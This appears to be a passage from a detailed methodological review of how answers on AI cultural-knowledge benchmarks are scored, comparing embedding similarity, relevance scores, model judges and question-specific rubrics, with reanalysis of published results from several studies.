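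The scorer first normalises the text by converting Western and Arabic numerals to Persian ones, replacing Arabic letter forms with Persian ones, and stripping vowel marks, extra spaces and final punctuation. It also removes very common words and splits the answer at commas and at words such as "and" or "or". An embedding model for Persian, maux-gte-persian-v3, then turns each piece into a vector of 768 numbers. The scorer compares every piece with every entry in the key and accepts the answer if the highest cosine similarity is above 0.85. Long answers benefit because each extra piece is another chance to match.

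For comparison, Iranmanesh and colleagues also scored the answers by exact match and by a model judge, GPT-5, which they asked whether the response matched any valid answer in meaning. These are the percentages that each method accepted on the *BLEND* questions, for seven of the models:

| Model | Exact match | Model judge | Embedding | Embedding with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
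| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.6 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.3 | 31.1 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 25.0 | 23.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| AVA-LLaMA-3 8B | 49.8 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 58.6 |
| PersianLLaMA 13B | 21.9 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

GPT-5's score for the same answers varies by about 14 points depending on the scoring method. It trails Claude Opus 4.1 by six points on exact match, but the two are level on embedding scores.

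The "exact match" column probably doesn't report strict exact match. An answer identical to a key entry would also get a perfect ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap of single words, but GPT-5 got a perfect ROUGE-1 on only 42.1% of the questions. Iranmanesh and colleagues took their lemmatising from *BLEND* and may have taken its containment rule as well. That would explain why PersianLLaMA passes 21.9% of the questions by matching although the judge accepts none of its answers, since a rambling answer can contain the right word by accident. The embedding scorer correctly rejects most of these answers.

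Normalisation raises embedding scores by only a small amount, under two points, for 14 of the 15 models, but by 16 points for AVA-LLaMA-3.

According to the abstract, the hybrid method improves "scoring consistency" by 10% over exact match. The figure probably refers to the average score on *BLEND*, which rises from 46.3 to 56.2 across the 15 models. But a higher average doesn't make a scorer more consistent or accurate, and nearly half of the rise comes from Phi-4 and Qwen. Phi-4 ranks twelfth of 15 by exact match and by the judge, but sixth by embedding, ahead of the much larger LLaMA 3.1 70B. If its embedding score of 72.0 were right, the other two scorers would have missed about two thirds of its good answers. More likely, the embedding scorer accepted many wrong answers, or the score is a mistake.

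The embedding scores on the other two datasets don't look like independent measurements. On the stories, each of the 15 models has an embedding score exactly 5.000 points above its judge score. On the norms, 14 of the 15 do. The judge's scores correspond to whole numbers of answers, but 5% of the 592 stories is 29.6, so the embedding scores on the stories can't be counts of accepted answers. Until someone explains the pattern, only the *BLEND* scores are useful for comparing the two methods.

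### Right answers recovered or wrong ones admitted?

Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that their embedding scorer agrees with people better than the model judge does. Three annotators from the research team marked 70 of GPT-5's answers to the *BLEND* questions as correct or incorrect. The embedding scorer agreed with the majority on 95.1% of the answers (kappa 0.384), and the judge on 82.4% (kappa 0.244). The judge wrongly rejected nine answers and wrongly accepted three, even though it was also GPT-5.

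The paper does not give this breakdown for the embedding scorer, but we can work it out from the other figures. The percentages fit 61 answers for the embedding scorer and 68 for the judge, rather than 70. With 61 answers, 95.1% agreement means three disagreements. Only one set of counts also matches the published kappas for the majority and for each annotator. In that set, the embedding scorer accepts 60 of the 61 answers and the majority accepts 57, so all three disagreements are false accepts. We can work out the judge's counts the same way.

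| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding scorer, 61 answers | 0 of 57 | 3 of 4 | 95.1% |
| Model judge, 68 answers | 9 of 62 | 3 of 6 | 82.4% |
| Accepting everything, 61 answers | 0 of 57 | 4 of 4 | 93.4% |

A program that accepted every answer would have agreed with people on only one fewer answer than the embedding scorer did, and on more answers than the model judge did. When people accept more than 90% of the answers, high agreement with them mostly shows that a scorer is lenient.

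So the higher scores seem to come from both sources. Nine of the 12 answers the judge rejected were right according to the majority, which suggests that GPT-5 deserves much of the extra credit. But the embedding scorer also accepted three of the four wrong answers, and those are the kind of error that Ousidhoum and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Accepting wrong answers inflates a weak model's score more than a strong model's. Suppose a scorer accepts every right answer and three quarters of the wrong ones. A model that is right 93% of the time would score 98%, while one that is right 25% of the time would score 81%. Four wrong answers are far too few to estimate the real acceptance rate, but a rate of around three quarters would explain Phi-4's score.

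The sample was also unusually easy. The embedding scorer accepted 98% of its answers, compared with 84.7% of all GPT-5's *BLEND* answers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The annotators agreed with one another on only 80% to 86% of the answers, so the majority verdict is somewhat unreliable.

A fair test would need many wrong answers, from weak models as well as strong ones, and preferably answers of the same type as the correct one. For example, one PerCul-SAQ story describes a percussion instrument at a celebration of Nowruz, the Persian New Year. The reference answer is the tombak, a goblet-shaped drum, but GPT-5 answered with the daf, a frame drum. Iranmanesh and colleagues present this as an error but do not report the cosine similarity between the two names. If it is above 0.85, their scorer would have accepted the daf as correct.

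### Choosing a cut-off

Iranmanesh and colleagues describe their cut-off of 0.85 as "empirically determined" but don't report what data they used or how many errors other values produced. Their paper therefore gives no basis for using 0.85 with another language or embedding model.

A sounder way to set the cut-off is to have local raters mark a few hundred answers from several models, then count the false accepts and false rejects at each possible value. The builder can pick the value with the fewest errors, or a stricter one if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. The reported error rates should come from a second set of answers, since a cut-off will look better than it is on the answers used to choose it. Both sets need enough wrong answers to estimate the false-accept rate. If the scorer accepts 30 of 100 wrong answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage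 points either way, but with only four wrong answers the estimate is too imprecise to use.

A single cut-off may also affect speakers unequally. The Persian embedding model was trained on formal text, and Iranmanesh and colleagues warn that it may not suit colloquial Persian, in which "nān" (bread) becomes "nun". Using 0.85 in two languages also doesn't make the marking equally strict in both. To compare languages, the builder should look for cut-offs that give similar error rates. If there are none, the comparison is unsafe.

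Evaluators can also use two cut-offs, accepting answers that score above the higher one, rejecting those below the lower one and sending the rest to a person. This saves work only if few near misses score above the higher cut-off.

### Comparing an answer with the question

Many evaluations have no answer key at all. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, designed an answer relevance score for systems that look up documents before they reply, where reference answers are often unavailable. A language model reads the answer, without the question, and writes several questions that it could be answering. The scorer embeds these and averages their cosine similarity to the real question:

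AR = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the original question and q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones. The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives three as the default for n. The reasoning is that a good answer should contain enough information to reconstruct the question. If someone asks where France is and what its capital is, the answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, so it scores lower than an answer that also mentions Paris.

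The relevance score doesn't measure whether an answer is true, as Es and colleagues state. In an example from Ragas, the answer that the first Super Bowl took place on January 15, 1967 scores 0.917. If the answer gave the wrong year, 1977, the language model would probably still generate a question about when the first Super Bowl was, so the score would hardly change. The full framework has a separate score for whether the retrieved documents support the answer, but a cultural test without documents can't use it.

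Es and colleagues originally validated the relevance score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, pairing an ordinary answer to each question with a deliberately incomplete one. The score matched human annotators' choices in 78% of the pairs, compared with 52% for ChatGPT's ratings out of ten. This is evidence that the score can detect missing information, but the test didn't cover false or generic answers.

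Short answers can also score too low. Given only the word "samosa", a language model might generate "Which fried pastry is popular in South Asia?", which is very different from a question about school snacks. A correct one-word answer can therefore score lower than a vague paragraph that repeats the question's wording. Asking for full sentences would reduce this effect, but the vague paragraph would still score well.

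Later versions of Ragas added a rule against evasive answers. The language model that writes the questions also marks the answer as noncommittal if it is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", without using a *BLEND*-style answer key. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a Japanese guide to the prompts, reproduces the code from version 0.3. The score drops to zero only if the model marks the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, the documentation for a reimplementation, describes the same rule, but Ragas's own documentation doesn't mention it.

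One miss in three attempts is therefore enough to restore the full score. If the model detects a vague answer 80% of the time, and the three attempts are independent, it will detect it in all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). The prompt's examples are "I don't know" and "I'm not sure", which are much easier to identify than a paragraph about how snacks vary by family. The rule also gives an honest "I don't know" a zero but lets a confident false answer keep its high score.

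### The six answers again

For the invented question about school snacks, with "samosa" and "banana" in the key, the two procedures would probably behave as follows, though the actual results would depend on the embedding model and the cut-off.

| | Answer | Local rater | Similarity to the key | Relevance to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "samosa" | Right | Accepts: identical to an entry | Probably low: one word says little about the question |
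| (b) | "fried samosas, usually" | Right | Probably accepts: nearly the same meaning | Probably low, as for (a) |
| (c) | "spring roll" | Wrong | May accept: a similar kind of food | Probably low, as for (a) |
| (d) | A list of five foods that includes samosa | Partly right | Accepts if it compares each food separately; otherwise uncertain | Middling: the list suggests a question about food |
| (e) | A polite paragraph that names no snack | Wrong | Probably rejects: not close to either food | High, unless the model marks it as noncommittal every time |
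| (f) | A common snack that no annotator named | Right | Depends on its resemblance to a samosa or banana | Probably low, as for (a) |

A similarity score can accept (f), which no string matcher could do, but only by chance, because the score doesn't depend on whether children there eat the food. A fried pastry missing from the key might pass because it resembles a samosa, while boiled eggs might fail because they don't. A relevance score would probably be highest for (e), the only answer that wouldn't help a visitor decide what to bring.

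## A model judge that compares the answer with a reference

Similarity scores don't reliably distinguish a samosa from a spring roll, and relevance scores don't measure factual accuracy. A model judge can in principle do better because it reads the answer in the context of the question. For each answer, a program sends the judge the question, the reference (a single answer or the whole answer key), the answer and instructions. The program then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply.

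Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, divide the judge's instructions into a role, grading criteria and an output format. In their own prompt for question answering, the judge is an assistant that evaluates answers in a named language. It must ignore the answer's length, write a justification of one or two sentences, and then finish with "correct" or "incorrect". Because a language model produces text from left to right, the justification can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

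### Four sets of instructions

The simplest instruction, which Iranmanesh and colleagues used in their Persian test, is to decide whether the answer matches the reference in meaning, yes or no. It doesn't specify how close the match must be, so the judge must determine, for example, whether "bread" is acceptable when the reference is "croissant".

In *LoraxBench*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades "factual correctness" from 1 to 5. An answer gets 5 if it is completely correct and agrees with the reference, 3 if it is partially correct with noticeable errors, and 1 if it is completely incorrect or irrelevant. The instructions don't cover vague answers or lists of guesses.

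Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CrossCult-KIBench*, give their judge much more detail. They test methods for adding cultural knowledge to models that answer questions about images, such as whether people in China would mind someone standing in the middle of an escalator. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, receives the texts without the image and scores agreement in meaning from 0 to 10. One instruction is "Do not reward verbosity, style, or fluency." Others set limits on the score:

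- An answer that contradicts the reference gets at most 2.
- An answer that only describes the scene gets at most 4.
- Extra detail is harmless unless it changes the reference's position, in which case the answer gets at most 5.
- An answer that turns a clear position into a vague one usually gets 6 to 8.

*CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge to grade short answers and essays about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Because good essays can differ widely, the judge marks an answer wrong if it conflicts with the cultural knowledge in the reference. But the paper also says the judge checks that the answer agrees with the reference's key content, which is a stricter test.

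The invented question about school snacks, with "samosa" and "banana" as the references, shows the difference. These predictions are based on the wording of each instruction and assume the judge follows it literally.

| | Answer | Local rater | Yes-or-no match | 1 to 5 | 0 to 10 | Conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "samosa" | Right | Yes | 5 | 10 | Right |
| (b) | "fried samosas, usually" | Right | Yes | 5 | 9 or 10 | Right |
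| (c) | "spring roll" | Wrong | No | 1 or 2 | 0 to 3 | Probably right |
| (d) | A list of five foods that includes samosa | Partly right | Probably yes | 3 to 5 | 5 to 9 | Right |
| (e) | A polite paragraph that names no snack | Wrong | No | 1 or 2 | Anything from 0 to 8 | Right |
| (f) | A common snack that no annotator named | Right | No | 1 or 2 | 0 to 3 | Probably right |

A test that checks only whether an answer conflicts with the reference could accept all six. The generic paragraph passes because it makes no claim that could conflict with anything. The spring roll may pass too, since children can eat both samosas and spring rolls. The test accepts (f) only because it accepts nearly everything. A test that requires the answer to match the reference rejects the paragraph and the spring roll, but it also rejects (f).

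It is unclear how literally the judge in *CultureScope* applied the conflict rule. PolyLM-7B, the weakest model in the study, scored only 6% to 14% across all question formats. If the judge had passed every free-text answer that didn't conflict with the reference, PolyLM-7B should have scored higher, unless free-text questions were a small part of the test.

The 0-to-10 instructions are hardest to apply to (e). The rule that gives a vague answer 7 seems to suit questions about attitudes, where "some people might mind" is a weaker version of "people mind". A paragraph that names no snack has no position to weaken, so a judge could reasonably treat it as irrelevant and give it 0, or apply the rule and give it 7. The rule is generous even on questions about attitudes. A model that always gave a vague version of the right position would average about 7, while Zeng and colleagues' two models averaged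 4.0 and 4.5 on the main test before they added any knowledge.

### What the scores show

Zeng and colleagues also report ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, for the same answers, and the two scores can rank methods differently. Retraining Qwen3.5-9B on the right answer gave a higher ROUGE-L than putting the right answer in the prompt as an example (55.9 against 47.3), but a lower judge score (6.4 against 8.1). A judge that recognises paraphrases would produce this pattern, but without human ratings it is impossible to tell which ranking is right.

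One simple check in the benchmark shows that the judge can recognise identical answers, which is the minimum one should expect. To measure side effects, Zeng and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after a change. When the model is unchanged, the two texts are the same, and the judge gave these pairs an average of at least 9.89 out of 10.

Near misses are harder to score. In the reference answer to the escalator question, standing in the middle is usually fine because people now put more emphasis on standing firmly for safety. The judge gave a 7 to one model's answer that people usually regard this as a normal security procedure and cooperate. Both answers suggest that people usually don't mind, but the model's answer appears to be about a security check.

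*LoraxBench* compares its judge with containment match on factual questions in Indonesian and 19 local languages. The questions come from a dataset based on Indonesian Wikipedia, so they cover encyclopedic facts rather than customs. The paper charts the comparison by language and by model, and describes the two methods as showing "a similar trend".

Similar trends don't imply similar scores, partly because *LoraxBench* divides each grade by 5, so a completely wrong answer still scores 0.2. By containment match, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 16.5% of the questions in casual Javanese correctly. If a judge agreed with all of those verdicts, giving 5 to the right answers and 1 to the wrong ones, the converted average would be 0.165 + 0.835 × 0.2, or about 33%. Subtracting 1 from each grade and then dividing by 4 would give wrong answers 0 instead.

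A similar trend also doesn't show that either method is accurate. A string matcher may miss correct answers in Buginese because of word endings, while a judge may miss them because the model handles Buginese poorly. Both would then give low scores for the same language. *LoraxBench* raises the question of whether a model judge is reliable for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The comparison can't answer that question without human ratings of the same answers.

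### Annotators check the judge

Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) did ask people to check the model judge in *VIDEONORMS*. In this benchmark, models watch short clips from American and Chinese television shows, decide whether a character follows or breaks a social norm, and cite evidence from what people say and do. The judge, GPT-5, compares this evidence with reference evidence and scores it from 1 to 5.

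The scale separates noticing a cue from interpreting it. An answer gets 3 if it captures the behaviour but gives no reasoning, and needs the same reasoning as the reference to get 4 or 5. In one example, the reference answer is that a woman smiles and makes eye contact with the people she is thanking, which indicates sincerity. A model's answer got 3 for stating only that the person was smiling and seemed to be in a friendly conversation.

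Two expert annotators for each country examined 100 of the judge's verdicts and marked whether each followed the scale. At least one annotator faulted 5 of the American verdicts and 6 of the Chinese ones. Varimalla and colleagues call the task easy because the judge only has to compare two pieces of evidence, so they don't expect it to show cultural bias.

The argument is reasonable for the comparison itself, because a judge doesn't need to know much about Chinese manners to see that two descriptions of a smile agree. But with samples of 100, the true error rates could plausibly be from about 2% to 12%, so the check can't rule out a moderate difference between the countries. The annotators were also reviewing the judge's existing verdicts, and people may be more likely to approve a plausible score than to choose it independently.

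Most of the cultural difficulty came earlier, in preparing the references. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted the descriptions of norms and evidence, and three people from each country corrected them. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for the American shows and 42% to 53% for the Chinese ones. All three agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese items. Varimalla and colleagues left items with too little agreement out of the benchmark. Their check shows that GPT-5 can compare an answer with a carefully corrected reference, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could have written the reference or noticed a bad one.

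### When the judge and the reference disagree

What a model judge learned about the culture in training can affect how it grades, even when it has a reference. Suppose the reference is "samosa" and the answer is "spring roll". The judge may accept the answer if it learned that children in that country eat spring rolls. It may also reject an answer that matches the reference if the reference contradicts what it learned.

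The wording of the instructions can make a judge more or less likely to use its own knowledge. *LoraxBench* asks the judge to compare the answer with the reference and also to grade factual correctness, which gives it some licence to do so. Zeng and colleagues ask only how well the answer matches the reference in meaning. In the escalator example, their judge gave a score of 2, as the reference required, to an answer saying that standing in the middle would bother people.

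None of these benchmarks reports how often a judge overrides its reference, but an evaluator can test for this by changing the references. If "sushi" replaces "samosa" and "banana" as the reference, a judge that follows instructions should reject "samosa" and accept "sushi". The share of altered questions on which it does the opposite estimates how often it relies on its own knowledge over the reference. The test works best with plausible false references, because real disagreements between a judge and an answer key are seldom as obvious as in this example.

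A judge that always follows the reference will, like a string matcher, reject a correct answer such as boiled eggs if no annotator named it. Letting the judge use its own knowledge could prevent this, but the score would then depend partly on whether the judge and the model being tested agree, including on false claims that both learned from the same websites.

Mistakes in the reference can make the judge fail an accurate answer. Zhang and colleagues built the references in *CultureScope* by having GPT-4o summarise web pages. One resulting statement is that Spaniards drink moderately and that binge drinking is uncommon. An accurate essay describing heavy weekend drinking among some young people might fail because it conflicts with this statement. Zeng and colleagues use a single reference for the whole Arab region for each case, and they acknowledge that speakers of one language do not all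 share the same norms.

### The same answer in another language

A judge should give the same verdict when only the language changes. Fu and Liu tested this with five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. The judges graded parallel texts in 25 languages, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Every answer was the correct one from the dataset, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all.

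Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, and treated each language as a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the 25 values for yes-or-no verdicts in their main results average 0.24, and those for grades from 1 to 5 average 0.17. Based on these figures, changing the language often changes the verdict.

But kappa exaggerates the problem when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If a judge accepts a share p of the answers, two verdicts agree by chance with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is close to 1 when p is. Assuming that the reported acceptance rates and kappas cover the same verdicts, we can work back to how often two language versions of an answer received the same verdict:

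| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading comprehension | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa in the table but the most consistent verdicts. GPT-4o's results for mathematics are more worrying, because its verdicts differed in about one in five language pairs, even though a correct solution is still correct in Swahili or Telugu.

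The judge's decisions were more consistent with its English ones in European languages than in low-resource ones. On reading comprehension, kappa between English and either Spanish or German was 0.30 to 0.61. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. If a judge rejects more right answers in one language than in another, a cultural benchmark will show a false gap between cultures, just as it would with an unreliable lemmatiser.

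Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, gave judges a right or a wrong answer with equal probability, because a test with only correct answers can't show how often a judge accepts wrong ones. On questions about causes and effects, GPT-4.1 judged 82.8% of the answers correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 85.5%. On questions about choosing a story's ending, the figures were 94.6% and 92.5%.

Their kappas, from 0.18 to 0.44, don't fit these accuracies. If a judge is right 94.6% of the time across all the languages, it must give two versions of an answer the same verdict at least 89% of the time, because the verdicts can differ only when one is wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, kappa would then be at least 0.78, but the reported value is 0.29. The accuracy may cover fewer languages than the kappa does. Until the paper's coverage is clear, the accuracies are safer to use.

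Fu and Lu also tried to use the disagreements by having the judge translate each item into other languages, grade every version separately, and then reconsider after seeing its conflicting verdicts and reasons. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude by two to three percentage points. Taking a majority vote across languages was less reliable. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced accuracy on the questions about causes from 58.6% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. Translation may be even riskier for cultural answers, because the name of a local dish or ceremony may have no equivalent.

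Neither study gave the judges a separate reference answer or tested cultural questions. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving a mathematics problem, so a judge with a reference may be more consistent than the judges in these studies, but this remains to be tested. Few researchers seem to guard against inconsistent verdicts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that most relied on one judge, and it lists only one that combined the verdicts of several.

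### Judges that grade their own answers

According to the survey, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, had already found that models tend to favour their own output. If this also happens in cultural tests, it could be widespread, since 26 of the 33 papers in the survey used a GPT model as a judge.

A reference makes it harder for a judge to favour its own model's answers. The answer "samosa" looks the same whichever model wrote it, and when GPT-5 graded its own Persian answers, it rejected nine that people accepted. Favouritism is easier when the answer explains a funeral custom, because the judge may score familiar phrasing or organisation higher. A reference written by a model can introduce a similar bias, since models from the same family may describe a custom in similar terms.

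To measure the effect, an evaluator needs human ratings for answers from the judge's own model family and from other models. Suppose that people accept 70% of the answers in both groups, while the judge accepts 74% of those from its own family and 69% of the others. The judge's acceptance rate is four points too high for its own family and one point too low for the other models, a bias of five points. Without the human ratings, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the judge favored its own family or that family gave better answers.

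*LoraxBench* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash both as the judge and as one of the tested models, so its judge scores may be affected by this bias. In their main experiments, Zeng and colleagues used an OpenAI model to judge answers from InternVL and Qwen models against references drafted by a Google model. Separating the roles removes the most direct form of self-preference, but models from different companies can still have the same gaps in cultural knowledge.

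## Scoring with a rubric

Two good explanations of a funeral custom can differ in length, order and examples, so a single reference answer doesn't show a judge which parts matter. A rubric helps by listing what an answer needs. Some evaluators apply one set of scales to every answer. Others write separate criteria for each question, which takes far more work but puts local knowledge into the rubric.

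### The same scales for every answer

Graders in *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, score answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, localized tone and localized factuality, among other qualities. An answer gets 5 for tone if it uses formal or informal language in "a tone that is perfectly suited to the context". Graders have to know which form of address suits a Korean grandmother or a Moroccan shopkeeper, because the scale does not specify it.

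Uzor and colleagues also used general scales for their questions about Igbo culture. Their rater scored each explanation 0, 1 or 2 on cultural accuracy, richness of detail, language quality and fit to the situation. An accuracy score of 2 means "completely accurate and culturally specific", 1 means partly accurate or superficial, and 0 means wrong, fabricated or blank.

General scales take little work to write because one page of instructions covers thousands of questions. But they contain no facts about any culture, so the scores are only as good as the grader's own knowledge.

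### Separate criteria for each question

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark for which 261 experts from across India wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages. For each question, they listed what an ideal answer should include or avoid, and gave each criterion points according to its importance. A model judge then checks an answer against the criteria one at a time.

The wording of a criterion determines how much the judge has to know. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) instructs rubric writers to replace "Mentions the capital of Canada" with "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", which a judge can check without knowing any geography. Each criterion must also test only one thing, and no two criteria may penalise the same error.

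Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, give the scoring formula:

Score = 100 × (Σ wᵢxᵢ − Σ pⱼeⱼ) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of points for positive criterion i, and xᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Similarly, pⱼ is the penalty for error j, and eⱼ is 1 if the answer contains the error and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by the positive points available, so a perfect answer scores 100%. The score has no lower limit, because penalties can exceed the points earned.

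Suppose the rubric for the invented question about school snacks is:

- +5 for naming a snack that is common among school children there
- +3 for saying which children eat it, such as an age group or a region
- +2 for a suitable tone
- −4 for presenting a neighbouring group's snack as the local one

The generic paragraph about family and tradition has a suitable tone but meets no other criterion, so it earns 2 of 10 points. A general rubric might instead give one point each for clarity, respect and acknowledging diversity, and the same paragraph would then get full marks.

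The table assumes that spring rolls are the neighbouring group's snack, that the list in (d) includes them, and that all six answers pass on tone.

| | Answer | Local rater | Question's own rubric | General rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "samosa" | Right | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| (b) | "fried samosas, usually" | Right | 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| (c) | "spring roll" | Wrong | −2 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| (d) | A list of five foods that includes samosa | Partly right | 3 of 10 | 2 or 3 of 3 |
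| (e) | A polite paragraph that names no snack | Wrong | 2 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| (f) | A common snack that no annotator named | Right | 2 or 7 of 10 | 2 of 3 |

The general rubric gives "samosa" and "spring roll" the same score and scores the paragraph higher than both. The other rubric ranks five of the six answers sensibly, and it is the first scorer so far to mark down the list for its wrong guesses.

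Answer (f) is still a problem. If the first criterion lists samosa and banana as the acceptable snacks, a good snack missing from the list gets no credit, as with an answer key. If the criterion accepts any common snack, the judge needs accurate information about what children there eat.

The score also depends on whether the rubric subtracts points for an error or awards points for avoiding it. If the rubric drops the −4 and instead gives +4 for not naming a neighbour's snack, the total available rises to 14. The generic paragraph then earns 6 of 14, or 43%, more than double its previous score, because an answer that makes no claims avoids every error. A blank page would get 4 of 14. OpenAI describes the final score as the points for criteria satisfied out of the total possible, which leaves unclear how the benchmark counts the things to avoid.

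### Penalties in practice

In both Arabic studies, native speakers write the positive criteria before seeing the answers to be graded, so the same criteria apply to every model. An expert then reads each answer and adds a penalty for every error in it.

One Iraqi question asks for the everyday names of the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, which come from the notes' red and green colours. The rubric has 37 points: 10 for each name, 8 for explaining the colours, 5 for keeping to the two notes and 4 for natural Iraqi dialect. Meta's Muse Spark earned none. It gave the word for 250 dinars as the name of the 25,000 note, attributed the names to inflation after 2003 and made four other errors. The penalties totalled 26 points, so it scored −26/37, or −70.3%.

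A wrong answer therefore scores lower than no answer, which makes sense if a user might act on it. But penalties for related mistakes can add up quickly. Muse Spark lost the 5 points for staying on topic because it discussed other banknotes, and lost another 9 for getting two of their names wrong.

Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues applied the method to 31 questions in Saudi dialect. One question is what a friend means by an expression that literally translates as "may God whiten your face" but is a warm way of saying thank you. Human graders gave four recent models averages between 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) and 53.1% (Kimi K3), and every model scored below zero on at least one question. Because there were few questions and scores varied widely, each average has a standard error of three to six points, so the top three models are effectively tied.

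The graders recorded 466 errors, and only 11.2% were fabrications. Misleading or unclear framing, which includes the wrong level of formality and distorted significance, was the largest category at 37.3%. These errors are close to what *JuICE* calls thick errors. A model might explain a Saudi idiom in flawless formal Arabic and still miss how people use it. But the category is broad and depends heavily on the grader's judgement, and Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues have not yet measured whether two graders would agree on it. The percentages count errors rather than lost points, and the heavy penalties behind the negative scores usually came from fabrications and customs attributed to the wrong group.

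All three benchmarks are deliberately hard. The Arabic teams revised or discarded questions that a model answered perfectly in a trial, and OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed. A score of 50% on such a test doesn't mean that a model would fail half the questions people ordinarily ask.

### Whose rubric?

Penalties make scores from different graders hard to compare. An answer that earns 7 of 10 positive points scores 30% if the grader records one 4-point error, but −50% if a stricter grader records three such errors in the same text. Dividing by the positive points available does not correct this.

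Rubric scores depend on how strict the experts are, which made it hard for Abdoli and colleagues to compare Egypt with Iraq. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.8% on Egyptian cultural questions and 16.7% on Iraqi ones, but the Egyptian experts wrote fewer penalties and passed answers more readily. Per answer, the Iraqi experts recorded customs or terms attributed to the wrong group about 117 times as often as the Egyptians did, and misleading framing about 39 times as often. For fabrications, which leave less room for leniency, the ratio was only 1.7. The models may well know less about Iraq, but we can't tell from these scores how much less.

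A detailed rubric can also apply one culture's standards to another. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested a sexual and reproductive health chatbot built for an underserved community in India. They used 330 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical advice, and its automated grader, which scores each answer with a rubric. The scores were consistently low, but trained annotators and public health experts found many of the answers medically accurate and suitable for the community. The rubrics contained Western assumptions about health insurance, the law on breastfeeding in public, and which fish are safe to eat during pregnancy, so even a judge that followed them perfectly would have rejected good answers.

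### Model judges with an expert's rubric

Abdoli and colleagues had five recent models grade 302 answers using the experts' rubrics, then compared the resulting percentages with the experts' scores. No model graded answers from its own company's models.

| Judge | Average distance from the expert's score | Average amount above or below it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2 points | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6 | +3.3 |
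| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.4 | +6.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 13.0 | +2.0 |

Four of the five judges were too lenient on average. Grok 4.3 had the largest typical error but was only slightly lenient on average, because its overly high and overly low scores partly cancelled out. All five were 1.8 to 4.8 points further from the expert on cultural questions than on questions about language.

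These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. Experts wrote a penalty only when they had found the error, so the correct verdict on every penalty is that the error is present. A judge could get every penalty right by always marking the error as present, without reading the answer. The test therefore measures how well judges confirm errors that an expert has already described, which is much easier than finding them. This design also helps explain why the judges are lenient. The only mistake a judge can make on a penalty is to miss the error, which raises the score.

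In a real evaluation, nobody has read the new answers yet, so the evaluator must either predict the likely errors when writing the rubric or have the judge look for them unaided. Only one expert graded each answer, so it is also unknown how much two experts would have disagreed.

### Grading reasons as well as verdicts

*CURE*, the benchmark of questions about whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable and why, combines general scales with specific references. Vo and Koyejo grade explanations on four dimensions, each tested on a different dataset. GPT-5 judges the explanations, using instructions that describe the norm or symbol each one should cover. The table gives the range of average scores for the ten models they tested, on a scale from 0 to 1.

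| Dimension | What the explanation must do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Include every essential element of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Give the norm of the subgroup, such as an ethnic or religious community, and not just the wider society | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Explain what a cultural symbol means in the situation | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

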